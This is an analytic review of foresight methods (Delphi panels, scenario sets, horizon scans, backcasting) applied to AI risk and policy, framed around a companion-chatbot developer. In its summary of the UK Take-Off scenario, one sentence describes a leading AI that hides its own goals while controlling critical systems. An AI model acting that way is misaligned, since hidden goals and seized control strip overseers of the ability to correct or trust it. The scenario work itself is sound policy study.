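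Asking about desirability and likelihood separately is still useful to a team that depends on other people's decisions. Salieri's backcasting path to a friendlier business model needs regulators to ban the sale of extra messages by 2029. If a panel rates the ban 4.5 for desirability and 2 for likelihood, the developers should plan for a market without it. A single question about whether the ban is "important" would not show that the panel finds it desirable but unlikely.

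The second questionnaire covered how to keep the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, from becoming outdated. Two-thirds of the experts rated adequate money and staff for enforcement "very important", and the item averaged 4.44. A definition of AI that doesn't depend on particular technologies averaged 3.61, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment before they have to comply in full, averaged 3.39. These lower ratings usefully challenge European lawmakers' heavy reliance on both tools. The panel's rejection of continued industry self-regulation, at 80%, is less surprising, since only one of the 19 respondents in that round came from industry.

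### Two rounds without a revised answer

Ojanen and colleagues gave the experts only the general findings of the first round, partly because it had produced so much text, and asked new questions in the second. As a result, no expert reconsidered a rating after seeing another expert's reasons.

They defend this, and their decision to admit newcomers, by arguing that a Policy Delphi should bring out many views. Newcomers do widen the range of opinions, and the researchers saw no systematic difference between the new and the returning experts' ratings. But a Policy Delphi should also test the arguments. In the first round, one policymaker wrote that AI spreads faster than anyone can understand its effects, while an academic wrote that "regulation lags behind innovation" is an old claim and not always true. Neither had seen the other's comment. Both came back for the second round, so the researchers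 could have sent each of them the other's argument and asked for an answer, without forcing them to agree.

The study works well as two linked surveys but only partly as a Delphi, and its way of counting agreement doesn't suit a search for disagreement. When experts were asked whether safety concerns would restrict larger models, 41% said "unlikely" and 41% were neutral, which counts as high consensus under the researchers' rule. The comments are more informative. One expert doubted that any government would impose such limits, while another thought that safety was the wrong thing to focus on.

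Organisers of Policy Delphis have a lot of freedom, so readers can't infer much about a study's method from the name alone. *The art in policy Delphi practice*, a review of more than a hundred exercises, identifies 14 crucial decisions for organisers. Of these, readers should check at least whether participants saw one another's reasons and whether they could then change their answers.

### The Millennium Project's open panel

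The Millennium Project, the network behind the 2009 collection of foresight methods, has studied how governments might manage artificial general intelligence. It first put 22 questions to 55 leading figures in the field, then ran a real-time Delphi. According to its invitation, participants could edit their answers as often as they liked, which gave them more opportunity to revise than Ojanen's panel had.

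The Millennium Project's Delphi study produced a list of 41 possible requirements for governing artificial general intelligence and five models for an international authority. Participants answered only the questions they felt comfortable with, so their total number gives little indication of how many people judged any one proposal. The total is also unclear. *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (Di Berardo, 2026), an article for the Millennium Project, gives 225 experts from 65 countries, while the project's page for *Future AI* (2026) gives 335 people from 65 countries.

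The subject of the survey probably influenced who replied. The 2024 report is titled *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, and people who think such governance is unnecessary or impossible have little reason to answer questions about its requirements. The list is therefore better evidence of what options exist than of how much support they have. The organisers used it as a source of options for a set of scenarios that run to 2035.

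### Future orientation and practicality

Experts in these studies judge risks up to a set date, but they don't trace a chain of consequences. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because a shorter period would tie experts to what AI can do now, and a longer one would add uncertainty without making the results more useful. The panel judged how large each harm would be within that period. Nobody asked the panel what happens to families or schools once dependence on chatbots is common, the kind of question a Futures Wheel team works through in its second and third rings. The panel also rated a fixed list, so a risk absent from earlier frameworks could appear only in the comments.

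The organisers could have asked about consequences, but that would have added to the panel's work. A panellist in the risk study who rated eight risks in full already had to give 224 ratings of vulnerability and responsibility and spread 100 points 16 times. Saeri and colleagues say that finer categories would have been too much for a three-round Delphi.

A Delphi study can be laborious even when its subject is narrow. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers asked nine security experts how AI's growing abilities would affect cyberattacks. Their model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms had ten factors, each of which the experts judged at five levels of AI ability. Each of these 50 estimates consisted of a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence, so each expert gave 200 numbers in the first round,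 along with their reasons. The researchers estimated that every such model takes weeks or months.

Publication adds to the delay. Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026), of the research company Ipsos, ran a Delphi study for the UK government on how AI will change the skills people need. The work ran from November 2023 to March 2025, and the report came out in January 2026. The 272 experts gave their last answers in November 2025, almost a year before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. A team that relies on their 2030 probabilities today is using opinions formed before that estimate.

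A small study can be much quicker. Ojanen and colleagues ran their two rounds in nine weeks, although they had tested the questions at a workshop six months earlier. Recruitment is harder to speed up. Salieri's developers would have to invite about 110 people to get a panel of 12 at Ojanen and colleagues' response rate of 11%, or 60 people at the risk study's rate of 20%. A company that already knows a few clinicians and researchers could send fewer invitations, but it would be choosing people inclined to help it.

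The developers can avoid most of the work by using the panel only for risks they have no records of. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes this distinction for AI misuse. Experts on cyberattacks can base their estimates on decades of reported breaches, but experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that have never happened, so the result depends far more on their judgement. Salieri's team can estimate romance fraud from police reports and the complaints it receives, but it has no data on how five years with a companion affects a teenager's friendships. Three or four questions about that would be a reasonable use of a dozen experts' time.

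## Scenario, horizon-scanning and backcasting exercises on AI

A Delphi panel usually rates risks or policies one at a time, but a government has to plan for several of them changing together. Since 2023, governments, international bodies and think tanks have written sets of AI scenarios for this purpose. Horizon scans mainly about AI are less common, and backcasting on AI seems to be rarer still. Most organisers had policymakers in mind, so a product team such as Salieri's has to adapt the results.

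### The UK government's five futures

*AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), released in June 2026, describes five possible futures for the world in 2030. The Government Office for Science wrote them with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The team scored each future from 1 to 5 on six critical uncertainties: capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation. Capability is how good AI gets. Access covers how many companies and countries have the best systems and how freely others can use them, and security covers both loss of control and misuse.

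The method dates from 2023, when the team took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. They discarded the combinations whose outcomes were inconsistent, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In 2026 GO-Science kept the framework, gave job displacement its own axis, and rewrote every story.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, and legal and social worries keep organisations from giving AI much freedom. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best, so cheap, useful AI spreads, and so do cyberattacks. In Augmented Growth, AI matches an average person at most mental tasks, people still supervise it, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI is just as capable, but firms use it to replace staff, and much of the profit goes overseas. In Take-Off,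 AI outperforms experts at nearly every mental task, and the leading AI hides its own goals while controlling critical systems.

The table compares these futures with their nearest equivalents in the 2023 set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the 2023 score.

| 2026 future | Nearest 2023 future | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
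|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 4 | 1 → 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 5 | 2 → 1 |

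A difference of one point means little. GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the story but a 2 in its comparison with the older set. The capability scores are also relative to the year the team set them. A 1 in AI Disappoints meant systems that had improved somewhat since the early 2020s, while a 1 in Slow Burn means systems that write nearly all code and outperform experts in cybersecurity. Open Frontier's drop from 3 to 1 therefore doesn't mean its AI is weaker than the AI in the 2023 story.

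GO-Science reviewed its 2023 uncertainties and made only small changes because they still covered the main questions. The narratives became outdated sooner. The team had written them quickly for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the public first saw them in April 2025. A team with little time could keep its list of uncertainties for several years and rewrite the narratives annually.

### What the new set leaves out

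The 2023 future called Unpredictable Advanced AI has no direct successor in the new set. It scored 5 for both capability and access because it described very powerful models that anyone could use and change. GO-Science merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped, but in Take-Off the notable developers have stopped releasing downloadable models. No future in the new set scores above 3 on both capability and access, so a department worried about powerful models that anyone can download has to write its own.

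GO-Science left new UK government policy out of the scenarios so that officials could test their own policies against them. As a result, all five of the 2023 scenarios were grim. Augmented Growth is included for balance, but it departs slightly from this rule. In it, the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, have agreed on shared safety standards, which would hardly be possible without UK policy.

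GO-Science's figures for the pace of AI progress also need care, because they differ within the same publication. It cites METR's estimates of the longest software task that leading models complete about half the time, which rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months. Elsewhere, GO-Science puts the doubling time at about seven months.

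In the two futures where progress "continues", AI in 2030 can do tasks that might take an expert a month or longer. A working month is about 160 hours, and a task length of 12 hours would exceed that after four doublings. That would happen in mid-2028 if the length doubles every seven months, or in early 2027 if it doubles every three.

GO-Science has reasons to be more cautious than this arithmetic implies. METR's tasks are well-defined software jobs, and a model that fails half the time can't simply replace a worker. Even so, officials who treat the two middle futures as a continuation of current trends may be planning for a slowdown without realising it. METR's October finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up supports this concern.

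### How departments are meant to use the set

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In the first, officials choose the future they want and backcast from 2030. In the second, they stress-test a policy against all five futures, asking who would gain or lose in each and what they would have to change. The third covers three kinds of shock: policies that fail, trends that stop, and unexpected events. For Salieri, these might be an age check that children learn to get round, a supplier that stops selling access to its model, and a court ruling that every user owns a copy of their companion.

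In the worked example, a team at the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) took high AI capability as given, because they thought the main question was how the health system would deploy AI and who would benefit. They therefore used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, and extended each further into the future. They examined the effects on patients, staff, health care, social care and equity. Then they interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, coded the transcripts by theme, and revised the scenarios.

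The two dropped futures, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, are the ones in which public attitudes deter some uses of AI in health care. DHSC lists adoption among its remaining uncertainties, but adoption hardly varies across the three futures it kept, which score 4, 5 and 4. If DHSC planned to shorten waiting lists with automated diagnosis, the plan could pass in all three and still fail because patients refused it.

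Two of the stories are especially relevant to Salieri's developers. In Slow Burn, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. In Take-Off, many prefer them to human friends. Emotional dependence is therefore a problem in the futures with the least and the most capable AI, which suggests that the team shouldn't count on slower progress to prevent it. The other three stories don't mention it, but GO-Science warns that each story concentrates on its most pressing issues, so the omission doesn't mean dependence is rare there.

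The scenarios are more useful to Salieri's team for thinking about the market around the app. In Transformation Economy, two American companies make the leading models, and a small customer has little bargaining power. In Open Frontier, the team could run its own cheap model, but so could its users. The scenarios leave out new policy, including any new UK rules on companions, so the team would have to add regulation itself. GO-Science also suggests that people using the scenarios develop the social effects further, such as loneliness.

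### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also used morphological analysis, with more factors. Its researchers began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. Each is a precisely defined yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

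*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. In the Plateau, progress slows. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Diplomacy, countries respond to a major AI incident. Arms Race follows the US and China, and Take-off ends with AI far beyond human ability. The researchers started with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. They looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all combinations, or 128. They grouped the rest into ten main narratives, wrote them up year by year, and revised them with outside experts.

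To help readers, the researchers also placed the five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. They admit that these axes are imprecise. Nine parameters help ensure that a set of scenarios covers a wide enough range of possibilities, but readers still seem to need two dimensions to remember it.

The filtering involved judgements that a reader might dispute. Among futures without an international agreement, the researchers ruled out any in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its rivals and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other only if the front-runner is American. If a Chinese developer were two years ahead of everyone, both would hold, but the filter would still remove that future.

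They also left out a scenario with powerful downloadable models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers and they wanted fewer scenarios. Governments do need to prepare for misuse, but scenarios that include open models only when they cause harm can't help anyone weigh the models' benefits. Salieri's team, for instance, might want to know what would happen if it published its companion's model so that users never lose it.

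The researchers dropped job loss, one of the 16 parameters they removed, because they expected it to follow from how autonomous AI becomes. GO-Science instead gave job loss its own axis in 2026, to separate how widely people use AI from how it affects their jobs. The researchers' approach gives a tidier set of causes, but GO-Science's is better for impact assessment, because assessors want to know how AI affects people, and two societies with equally capable AI could treat their workers very differently.

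Twenty experts commented on the drafts in writing and in online discussions. The researchers excluded people with direct industry ties to keep the exercise independent of commercial interests. They describe the process as using elements of Delphi, but it was closer to peer review than to a Delphi study. The first draft of Arms Race assumed that competition would lead to acute conflict. In response to the experts' comments, the researchers wrote a second ending, in which the rivals settle into a long stand-off.

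### Four speeds of progress

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), presents four scenarios that differ only in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It draws on interviews, published research and extrapolated trends, and describes each scenario using the OECD's scale for nine abilities, including language, creativity, memory and social interaction. Each scenario also has two variants. Salieri's developers would benefit most from reading the Forgetful AI and Socially-Limited AI variants first, because a companion that remembered little or misjudged moods would be a very different product.

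They concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress, and the paper gives no probabilities.

The OECD and UK scenarios differ on the lowest plausible level of AI capability. In the OECD's slowest scenario, AI in 2030 is roughly where it was in October 2025, when the researchers stopped collecting evidence. GO-Science, writing a few months later, set its minimum at systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Progress has continued since October 2025, so anyone using the stalled scenario today should raise its starting level. Neither team gives likelihoods, so a reader can't tell whether GO-Science thinks a complete stall is impossible or just not worth planning for.

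Agreement between the sets is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, contributed to the think tank's scenarios and advised on or reviewed the UK's. Docherty also contributed to the scenarios from the think tank, whose expert group included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027". If all these sets feature a race between the US and China, part of the reason may be that they come from a small community whose members read one another's drafts.

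The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) draws on the Forum's community of chief strategy officers and uses the standard two-axis matrix, with how far AI advances on one axis and how well workers' skills keep up on the other. In the future called Supercharged Progress, AI makes exponential leaps and most people are ready to use it. The government and think-tank scenario sets have no axis for skills, although employers can influence skills far more easily than they can influence relations between the US and China.

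Most of these teams declined to attach probabilities to their scenarios. Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes an attempt to combine scenarios and probabilities. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wrote four possible states of the world in 2030. They gathered forecasts about them from professional forecasters and subject experts to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from AI. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach.

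### Stories written by users

Officials and researchers wrote all the futures above, though in 2023 GO-Science asked members of the public to react to its five scenarios, in a study by the research company Thinks. Participants agreed that safety was more important than capability. They found the risks easy to picture but the opportunities harder to grasp. GO-Science describes the study as smaller and quicker than it would have liked. The participants were also responding to scenarios in which experts had already decided what the risks were.

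For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos asked 106 Americans to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society, for better or worse. Each writer also explained why the effects were important and how they related to his or her values. The researchers then mapped the effects and compared them across groups of writers.

This procedure is useful for a product like Salieri because nobody has to fit a harm into an expert's categories. The scale in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study had no place for loneliness, but a user could describe it in a story about a father who stopped ringing his daughter. However, stories show what people can imagine, which films and news reports influence, and the number of stories that mention an effect doesn't show how common it will be. Salieri's developers could collect 30 stories from users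 and their relatives in a few days and add any new effects to the list they give their expert panel.

### Scans of AI in defence, ethics and health

Horizon scans on narrow subjects tend to find more specific issues than scenario exercises do. Hereth and colleagues published 12 issues on military AI. One is consent, because a soldier who has to work closely with an AI system may not be free to refuse. Another is whether attackers could hack a neural device connected to AI. A third, more philosophical issue is what it would be like for two people to link their brains directly.

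The ethics scan for the European Commission gives AI less prominence. SAEGE, a project that collects evidence for the Commission's independent ethics advisers, released a new edition of the scan in October. AI does not appear in any of the ten keywords in the catalogue entry for SAEGE (2026), which include technology sovereignty, rural development, digitalisation and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The advisers' website has one issue page on rural injustice and digitalisation and another on mirror life research.

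The advisers issued advice on "neuro-AI" a month earlier, so AI's absence from the keywords doesn't mean they are ignoring it. AI as a whole probably no longer counts as an emerging issue, so it turns up inside other subjects, such as digital services in villages. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, SAEGE's scanning should also provide early alerts. But a scan that covers all of science could easily miss a subject as small as a companion app, so Salieri's team can't rely on someone else's scan to warn it.

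The EU institutions also run a broader scan, the European Commission's *ESPAS Horizon Scanning*. Scanners across Europe send in "signs of new", and the organisers then assess which signals deserve a closer look or a decision. The sequence is much the same as in the conservation scans, but the audience is policymakers.

*Exploring tomorrow and beyond*, by the British ethics body the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, draws on a 2024 scan and covers AI, genomics and digital twins, which are computer models of individual patients. The council asks what happens to patients' control over their care when doctors offer treatment based on a prediction. The same question would arise if ArcLight, the fictional kidney system in Govers and colleagues' workshops, placed a patient lower on a transplant list because of a predicted outcome. Testing the system's accuracy wouldn't reveal this issue, since the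 patient could object even if the prediction were correct.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has since become critical of the methods themselves. For *An ethical lens for horizon scanning and foresight*, it brought together many foresight experts and heard that no existing approach lets decision-makers explore the ethical implications of new technology in any depth. Policymakers also tend to assume that good ethical analysis takes longer than they have.

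The council is developing its own quicker tools, so it has a stake in this conclusion, and "none" may be too strong. The weakness is real, though. Salieri's team can learn from a scan that free companion models now run on ordinary phones, but not whether a companion should ever discourage a user from leaving.

### Working backward from open AI

Two of the scenario sets narrowed the possibilities for open models. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, started with what people wanted from openness. At their workshop, people from several disciplines and sectors described desirable futures and the role of AI in them, then worked out actions that would lead there and listed research to do. This sequence is close to participatory backcasting.

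The most useful results are four disagreements that emerged when participants tried to turn their hopes into actions. Some treated openness as a goal in itself, others as a means to ends such as accountability. Some wanted more systems to be open, while others cared whether people could use them in practice, which takes computing power and skill. Participants also disagreed over whether openness should be compulsory or conditional, and whether it is enough without good governance.

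A vision such as "AI should be open and benefit everyone" would have hidden all four disagreements. Salieri's developers could have a similar problem if they wrote "users own their companions" as an end state. One person might take it to mean that the company must publish the model, and another that a user can download the chat history and a personality file. The first would require the company to give away its main asset, while the second would take a few weeks of work. The team would notice the difference only when it tried to set milestones.

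The workshop's 23 authors include academics and staff of Mozilla, the Open Source Initiative and the State of California, but none lists a large AI developer as an employer. This fits the researchers' aim of going beyond the narratives of dominant companies. But those companies control many of the steps on any path to open AI, so a plan made without them needs a column like the one in Salieri's table that shows who controls each milestone.

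In a related exercise, members of an OECD expert group described desirable and undesirable futures and used scenarios to explore how the world might reach the good ones and avoid the bad ones, according to the OECD's (2024) summary of the group's fifth meeting. GO-Science recommends backcasting to every department, although its worked example from DHSC is a stress test. These cases suggest that people working on AI policy like the idea of backcasting, but include few examples of a full path with dates, responsible people and a feasibility check.

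### Documented use and hoped-for use

Organisers often describe how they would like people to use their work, and this is easily mistaken for evidence of actual use. The table separates the uses that have some record.

| Exercise | Documented use | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| UK scenarios | DHSC adapted three of them | Officials tested strategies |
| OECD scenarios | Contribution to the International AI Safety Report 2026 | Experts used the findings in another report |
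| Canadian security scenarios | The Privy Council Office worked with the organisers | Officials took part |
| Centre for Future Generations' scenarios | Expert comments led to a second ending for Arms Race | The scenarios changed |
| Openness workshop | Participants produced actions and a research list | Participants made plans |

The Canadian example, *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), came out of a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, ran with the government office that supports Canada's prime minister. Staff from the government's foresight unit led two of the discussion groups. Officials who help run an exercise are probably more likely to remember it than those who are only sent the report, but taking part does not by itself change policy.

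The OECD reports that its paper contributed to the safety report in a note published with the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Writers of the safety report had also commented on the OECD's draft, so the influence was mutual. A citation of this kind can still affect policy because governments read the safety report, but it would be hard to trace a decision back to the scenarios.

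GO-Science makes the strongest claim, that departments across government have used its scenarios widely and still ask for them. Thirteen departments and agencies contributed to workshops on the new set, and the office was confident enough of demand to produce it. However, it describes only DHSC's use in detail, and in that case study officials explain how they adapted the scenarios without naming a strategy they changed as a result. They may well have changed several, but governments rarely publish the drafts that would show it.

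None of these exercises seems to have been evaluated by comparing decisions before and after it. GO-Science is well placed to run such an evaluation because its foresight team offers to help departments use the scenarios. It could ask each department to record its preferred policy and its confidence in that policy before the workshop, after it, and a year later. Some departments could wait six months for their workshop and serve as a comparison group, which Phadnis and colleagues lacked in their study of transport planners. GO-Science could keep the records confidential and publish only the number and kind of changes.

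## Who uses the methods, what they cost and what rules require

Organisers can rarely show that one exercise changed a decision, but researchers have counted how often governments and foresight practitioners use the methods. Official guides and published studies list the people and time each method needs. For a company selling AI in Europe, the law also affects the choice of method.

### Foresight in national AI strategies

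Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, read countries' AI strategies, action plans and budgets, and recorded which of eight foresight methods each government had used. They describe the sample as 15 to 20 strategies, but they list 20 countries, and every percentage they report fits a whole number of countries out of 20.

| Method | Share of strategies | Countries out of 20 |
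|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | 80% | 16 |
| Horizon scanning | 65% | 13 |
| Scenario development | 55% | 11 |
| Technology roadmapping | 45% | 9 |
| Trend extrapolation | 40% | 8 |
| Participatory workshops | 35% | 7 |
| Delphi | 25% | 5 |
| Cross-impact analysis (how one event changes the odds of others) | 20% | 4 |

Backcasting was not one of the eight methods, so the study gives no figure for it. The most similar method in the table is roadmapping, in which planners set out dated steps towards a goal but usually start from the present.

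Two researchers coded each document independently and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure covers goals and policy instruments as well as foresight methods. The researchers also counted implicit use, where a government applied a technique without naming it, so a strategy with a few pages on emerging trends might count as horizon scanning even if nobody had searched systematically. Delphi is harder to use without naming it because it needs anonymous rounds, which may explain part of the gap between Delphi and scanning. The paper doesn't separate explicit from implicit use for each method.

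The strategies are also old. Azin and Zandhessami describe a period from 2017 to 2025, but the latest date in their list is September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Governments may well use different methods now.

Most of the governments were planning industrial policy. Economic competitiveness was a goal in 95% of the strategies and ethical AI in 85%, but the researchers found that the plans for competitiveness were usually more detailed. Expert panels were strongly linked to goals for scientific leadership, and participatory methods were weakly linked to ethical goals. These figures are therefore weak evidence of which methods governments use to anticipate harm.

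### Popularity and effectiveness

Sixteen of the governments used expert panels and only five used Delphi, although in the experiments Rowe and Wright reviewed, Delphi did better than ordinary meetings more often than it did worse. The obvious reason is that a ministry can ask its existing advisers to meet next month. A method's popularity often reflects this kind of convenience, as well as habit and what the available consultants and software offer.

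User surveys are little help in judging whether a foresight method works. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports a survey of companies in which 98% agreed that foresight was highly effective for understanding customers' needs, and 99% said the same about finding new customers. When nearly everyone agrees, readers can't use the answers to tell good exercises from bad ones. The respondents had also chosen foresight or worked on it, and companies that tried it and gave up are less likely to answer such a survey. Two years earlier, the World Economic Forum noted that researchers had done surprisingly little to test what organisations gain from foresight.

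GO-Science admits in its toolkit that it is hard to prove afterwards that an idea came from foresight work. Its case studies are still more informative than a satisfaction score because they describe results. The UK's Food Standards Agency invited 300 people to a Delphi on the food system and used the findings to focus its research for the next two years. The Mineral Products Association, a trade body, ran a backcasting exercise with senior and young industry leaders and then published a new charter. But GO-Science chose these cases to illustrate its tools, so they don't show how often such exercises produce no results.

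A survey of use can show that certain kinds of organisations manage to run a method, and what obstacles they face. Repeating the survey every few years can show whether the method is spreading. Salieri's developers can take the 13 governments that used horizon scanning as a sign that guides and experienced people exist. They would need a comparison of results to learn whether scanning would find emotional dependence earlier than talking to users.

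### People, hours and months

The GO-Science toolkit has the most comparable figures on what each method takes. They describe fairly light versions for civil servants.

| Method | People | Working time | Calendar time | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | 2–3 organisers and up to 10 scanners at first | One short note a week each, then a half-day workshop | Several weeks, or continuous | Wide reading and some intuition |
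| Delphi | 1–2 organisers and 12–16 experts | Three questionnaires each | 3–6 months | Recruiting experts and analysing answers |
| Scenarios | At least 8–12 | 4–5 hours in person or 6 or more online, after a 2-hour session on drivers | Several weeks with scanning and testing | A facilitator, preferably with foresight experience |
| Backcasting | 8–16 | 4–5 hours over two workshops | Two workshops, plus preparation and writing up | A facilitator and people who know the subject |

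For Salieri, a scan takes 160 hours if ten scanners each spend two hours on a weekly note for six weeks and then attend a four-hour workshop. A Delphi panel of 14 people who each spend an hour on each of three questionnaires takes 42 hours of expert time, but an organiser who works on it one day a week for four months adds about 136. For scenarios, ten people need about 85 hours to map drivers, build the futures and stress-test the options. Backcasting takes ten people about 45 hours.

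Together the four methods would take about 470 hours, or twelve weeks of one person's work, not counting preparation and writing up. A start-up with 15 staff could just about spare that time for a major launch, but not for every update. A Futures Wheel takes six people 90 minutes, or nine hours in all.

Delphi takes little of each expert's time but is slow, and much of the delay is waiting for replies. Experts also drop out during these waits, as about a fifth of Saeri and colleagues' panel and nearly half of Ojanen and colleagues' first-round experts did. Scenario and backcasting teams avoid most of the delay and dropout because they finish in a day or two. However, everyone has to be free at the same time, and a school counsellor may find an afternoon workshop harder to fit in than three questionnaires she can answer in the evening.

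Time estimates differ most for scenario planning. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, an article from Queensland University of Technology in Australia, says scenario planning takes 12 to 18 months in many cases, while GO-Science allows several weeks for a sequence that includes interviews, scanning, scenarios and testing. The longer figure probably describes large projects with original research and many meetings with senior staff. The article also promotes generative AI as a faster alternative, so a long estimate strengthens its argument.

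A team with less time can use existing scenarios. GO-Science describes a one-day exercise in which 4 to 16 people take a set of scenarios, trace the effects of their plan with Futures Wheels, do a SWOT analysis and stress-test the plan. Salieri's developers could do this with the UK's 2026 futures, after adding regulation and loneliness to them. But they would miss the discussion in which a team discovers its own critical uncertainties.

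Interviews can partly replace a Delphi. Shell pioneered a technique in which the interviewer asks seven open questions, such as what the person would ask a time-traveller who knew the outcome. GO-Science reports that the first 12 to 15 interviews inside an organisation usually bring out most of the strategic issues. If each interview takes an hour, Salieri's team could finish them in two weeks. The interviews would show where people disagree, but participants wouldn't see each other's reasons and reconsider their own views.

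### AI tools in foresight work

The OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries in mid-2025, and two-thirds already used AI in their work. Of those who did, 69% used it for analysing or grouping trends, 63% for developing scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning (World Economic Forum, *AI in Strategic Foresight*, 2025).

Those percentages leave out the third of respondents who did not use AI. About 40% of all respondents used it for horizon scanning. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* mistakenly describes the 60% to 69% as shares of all participants. The list of tasks did not include Delphi or backcasting, so the survey can't show how often people use AI for either.

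The sample came from the Forum's own foresight network, the OECD's community of government foresight staff and the Dubai Future Foundation's network. Members of these networks already do foresight and have colleagues to share tools with, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show how many ordinary organisations use foresight, with or without AI. People interested in AI may also have been more likely to respond. The survey is about a year and a half old, and the models have improved considerably since.

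Practitioners most often valued AI for saving time (39%), followed by processing data (17%), generating ideas (12%) and developing scenarios (10%). Their main worry was unreliable or shallow output (30%). Others mentioned hidden reasoning and sources (12%) and a bias towards English-language, Western and historical material (10%). Only 27% of the AI users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for this work.

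One of the respondents' worries was that AI draws on existing knowledge and struggles with the unlikely signals and possible disruptions that a horizon scan is meant to find. A model can summarise 500 articles about companion chatbots in minutes, but its summary will tend to feature what most of them have in common. Salieri's scanners could instead ask it for the items that fit none of the main themes, and read those themselves.

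### How much time AI saves

Practitioners who use AI for simple research tasks estimate a gain of about 10% to 15% of the workflow. QUT's article describes a government pilot in which language models cut staff hours by 60% to 70% and costs by about 60%. The figures differ so much partly because the practitioners added AI to an existing routine, while the pilot gave it much more of the work. The pilot's figures also come from an article about how AI is transforming foresight, and they don't measure whether the results were as good.

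The most detailed evidence comes from the yearly planning process at Siemens Professional Education, Siemens's training arm. Rohrbeck, who led the earlier study of foresight and profits, followed the process with Szuppa and Schmidt. *Artificial intelligence in strategic foresight* (2026) compares the 2023 cycle, which people ran without AI, with the 2025 cycle, in which staff used generative AI for scanning, analysis and drafting.

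| | 2023, without AI | 2025, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to draft one trend profile | About 3.5 hours | About 1.25 hours |
| Outside reports analysed | 3 | 16 |
| Trends on the long list | 73 | 87 |
| Initiatives given priority | 4 | 8 |
| Length of the whole cycle | One planning cycle | Unchanged |

Staff saved 2.25 hours on each profile, or 45 hours for 20 profiles, and routine scanning and analysis work roughly halved. The cycle took as long as before because it follows the company's annual planning, and nobody had tried to shorten it. Spending on outside advice and tools rose moderately. Participants said that results were worthless if colleagues didn't trust them or feel involved, so the team still interviewed 57 experts about its AI-generated ideas.

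As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. By 2025 the team had two more years of experience and the models had changed. Szuppa works for the organisation he studied. The longer list isn't clearly an improvement, since participants found it harder to set priorities when more trends looked relevant.

Participants thought they were less likely to forget something important, but nobody counted the weak signals that either cycle missed. The rules may have excluded some, because staff chose every source before the AI saw it and a trend needed two independent sources to reach the long list. The two-source rule is sensible when a model does the reading, because it keeps out invented or unreliable claims. But it would also exclude a weak signal found in only one place, such as a forum post by a man who wants to name his chatbot as next of kin. Salieri's team could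 keep such items on a separate watch list until a second source appears.

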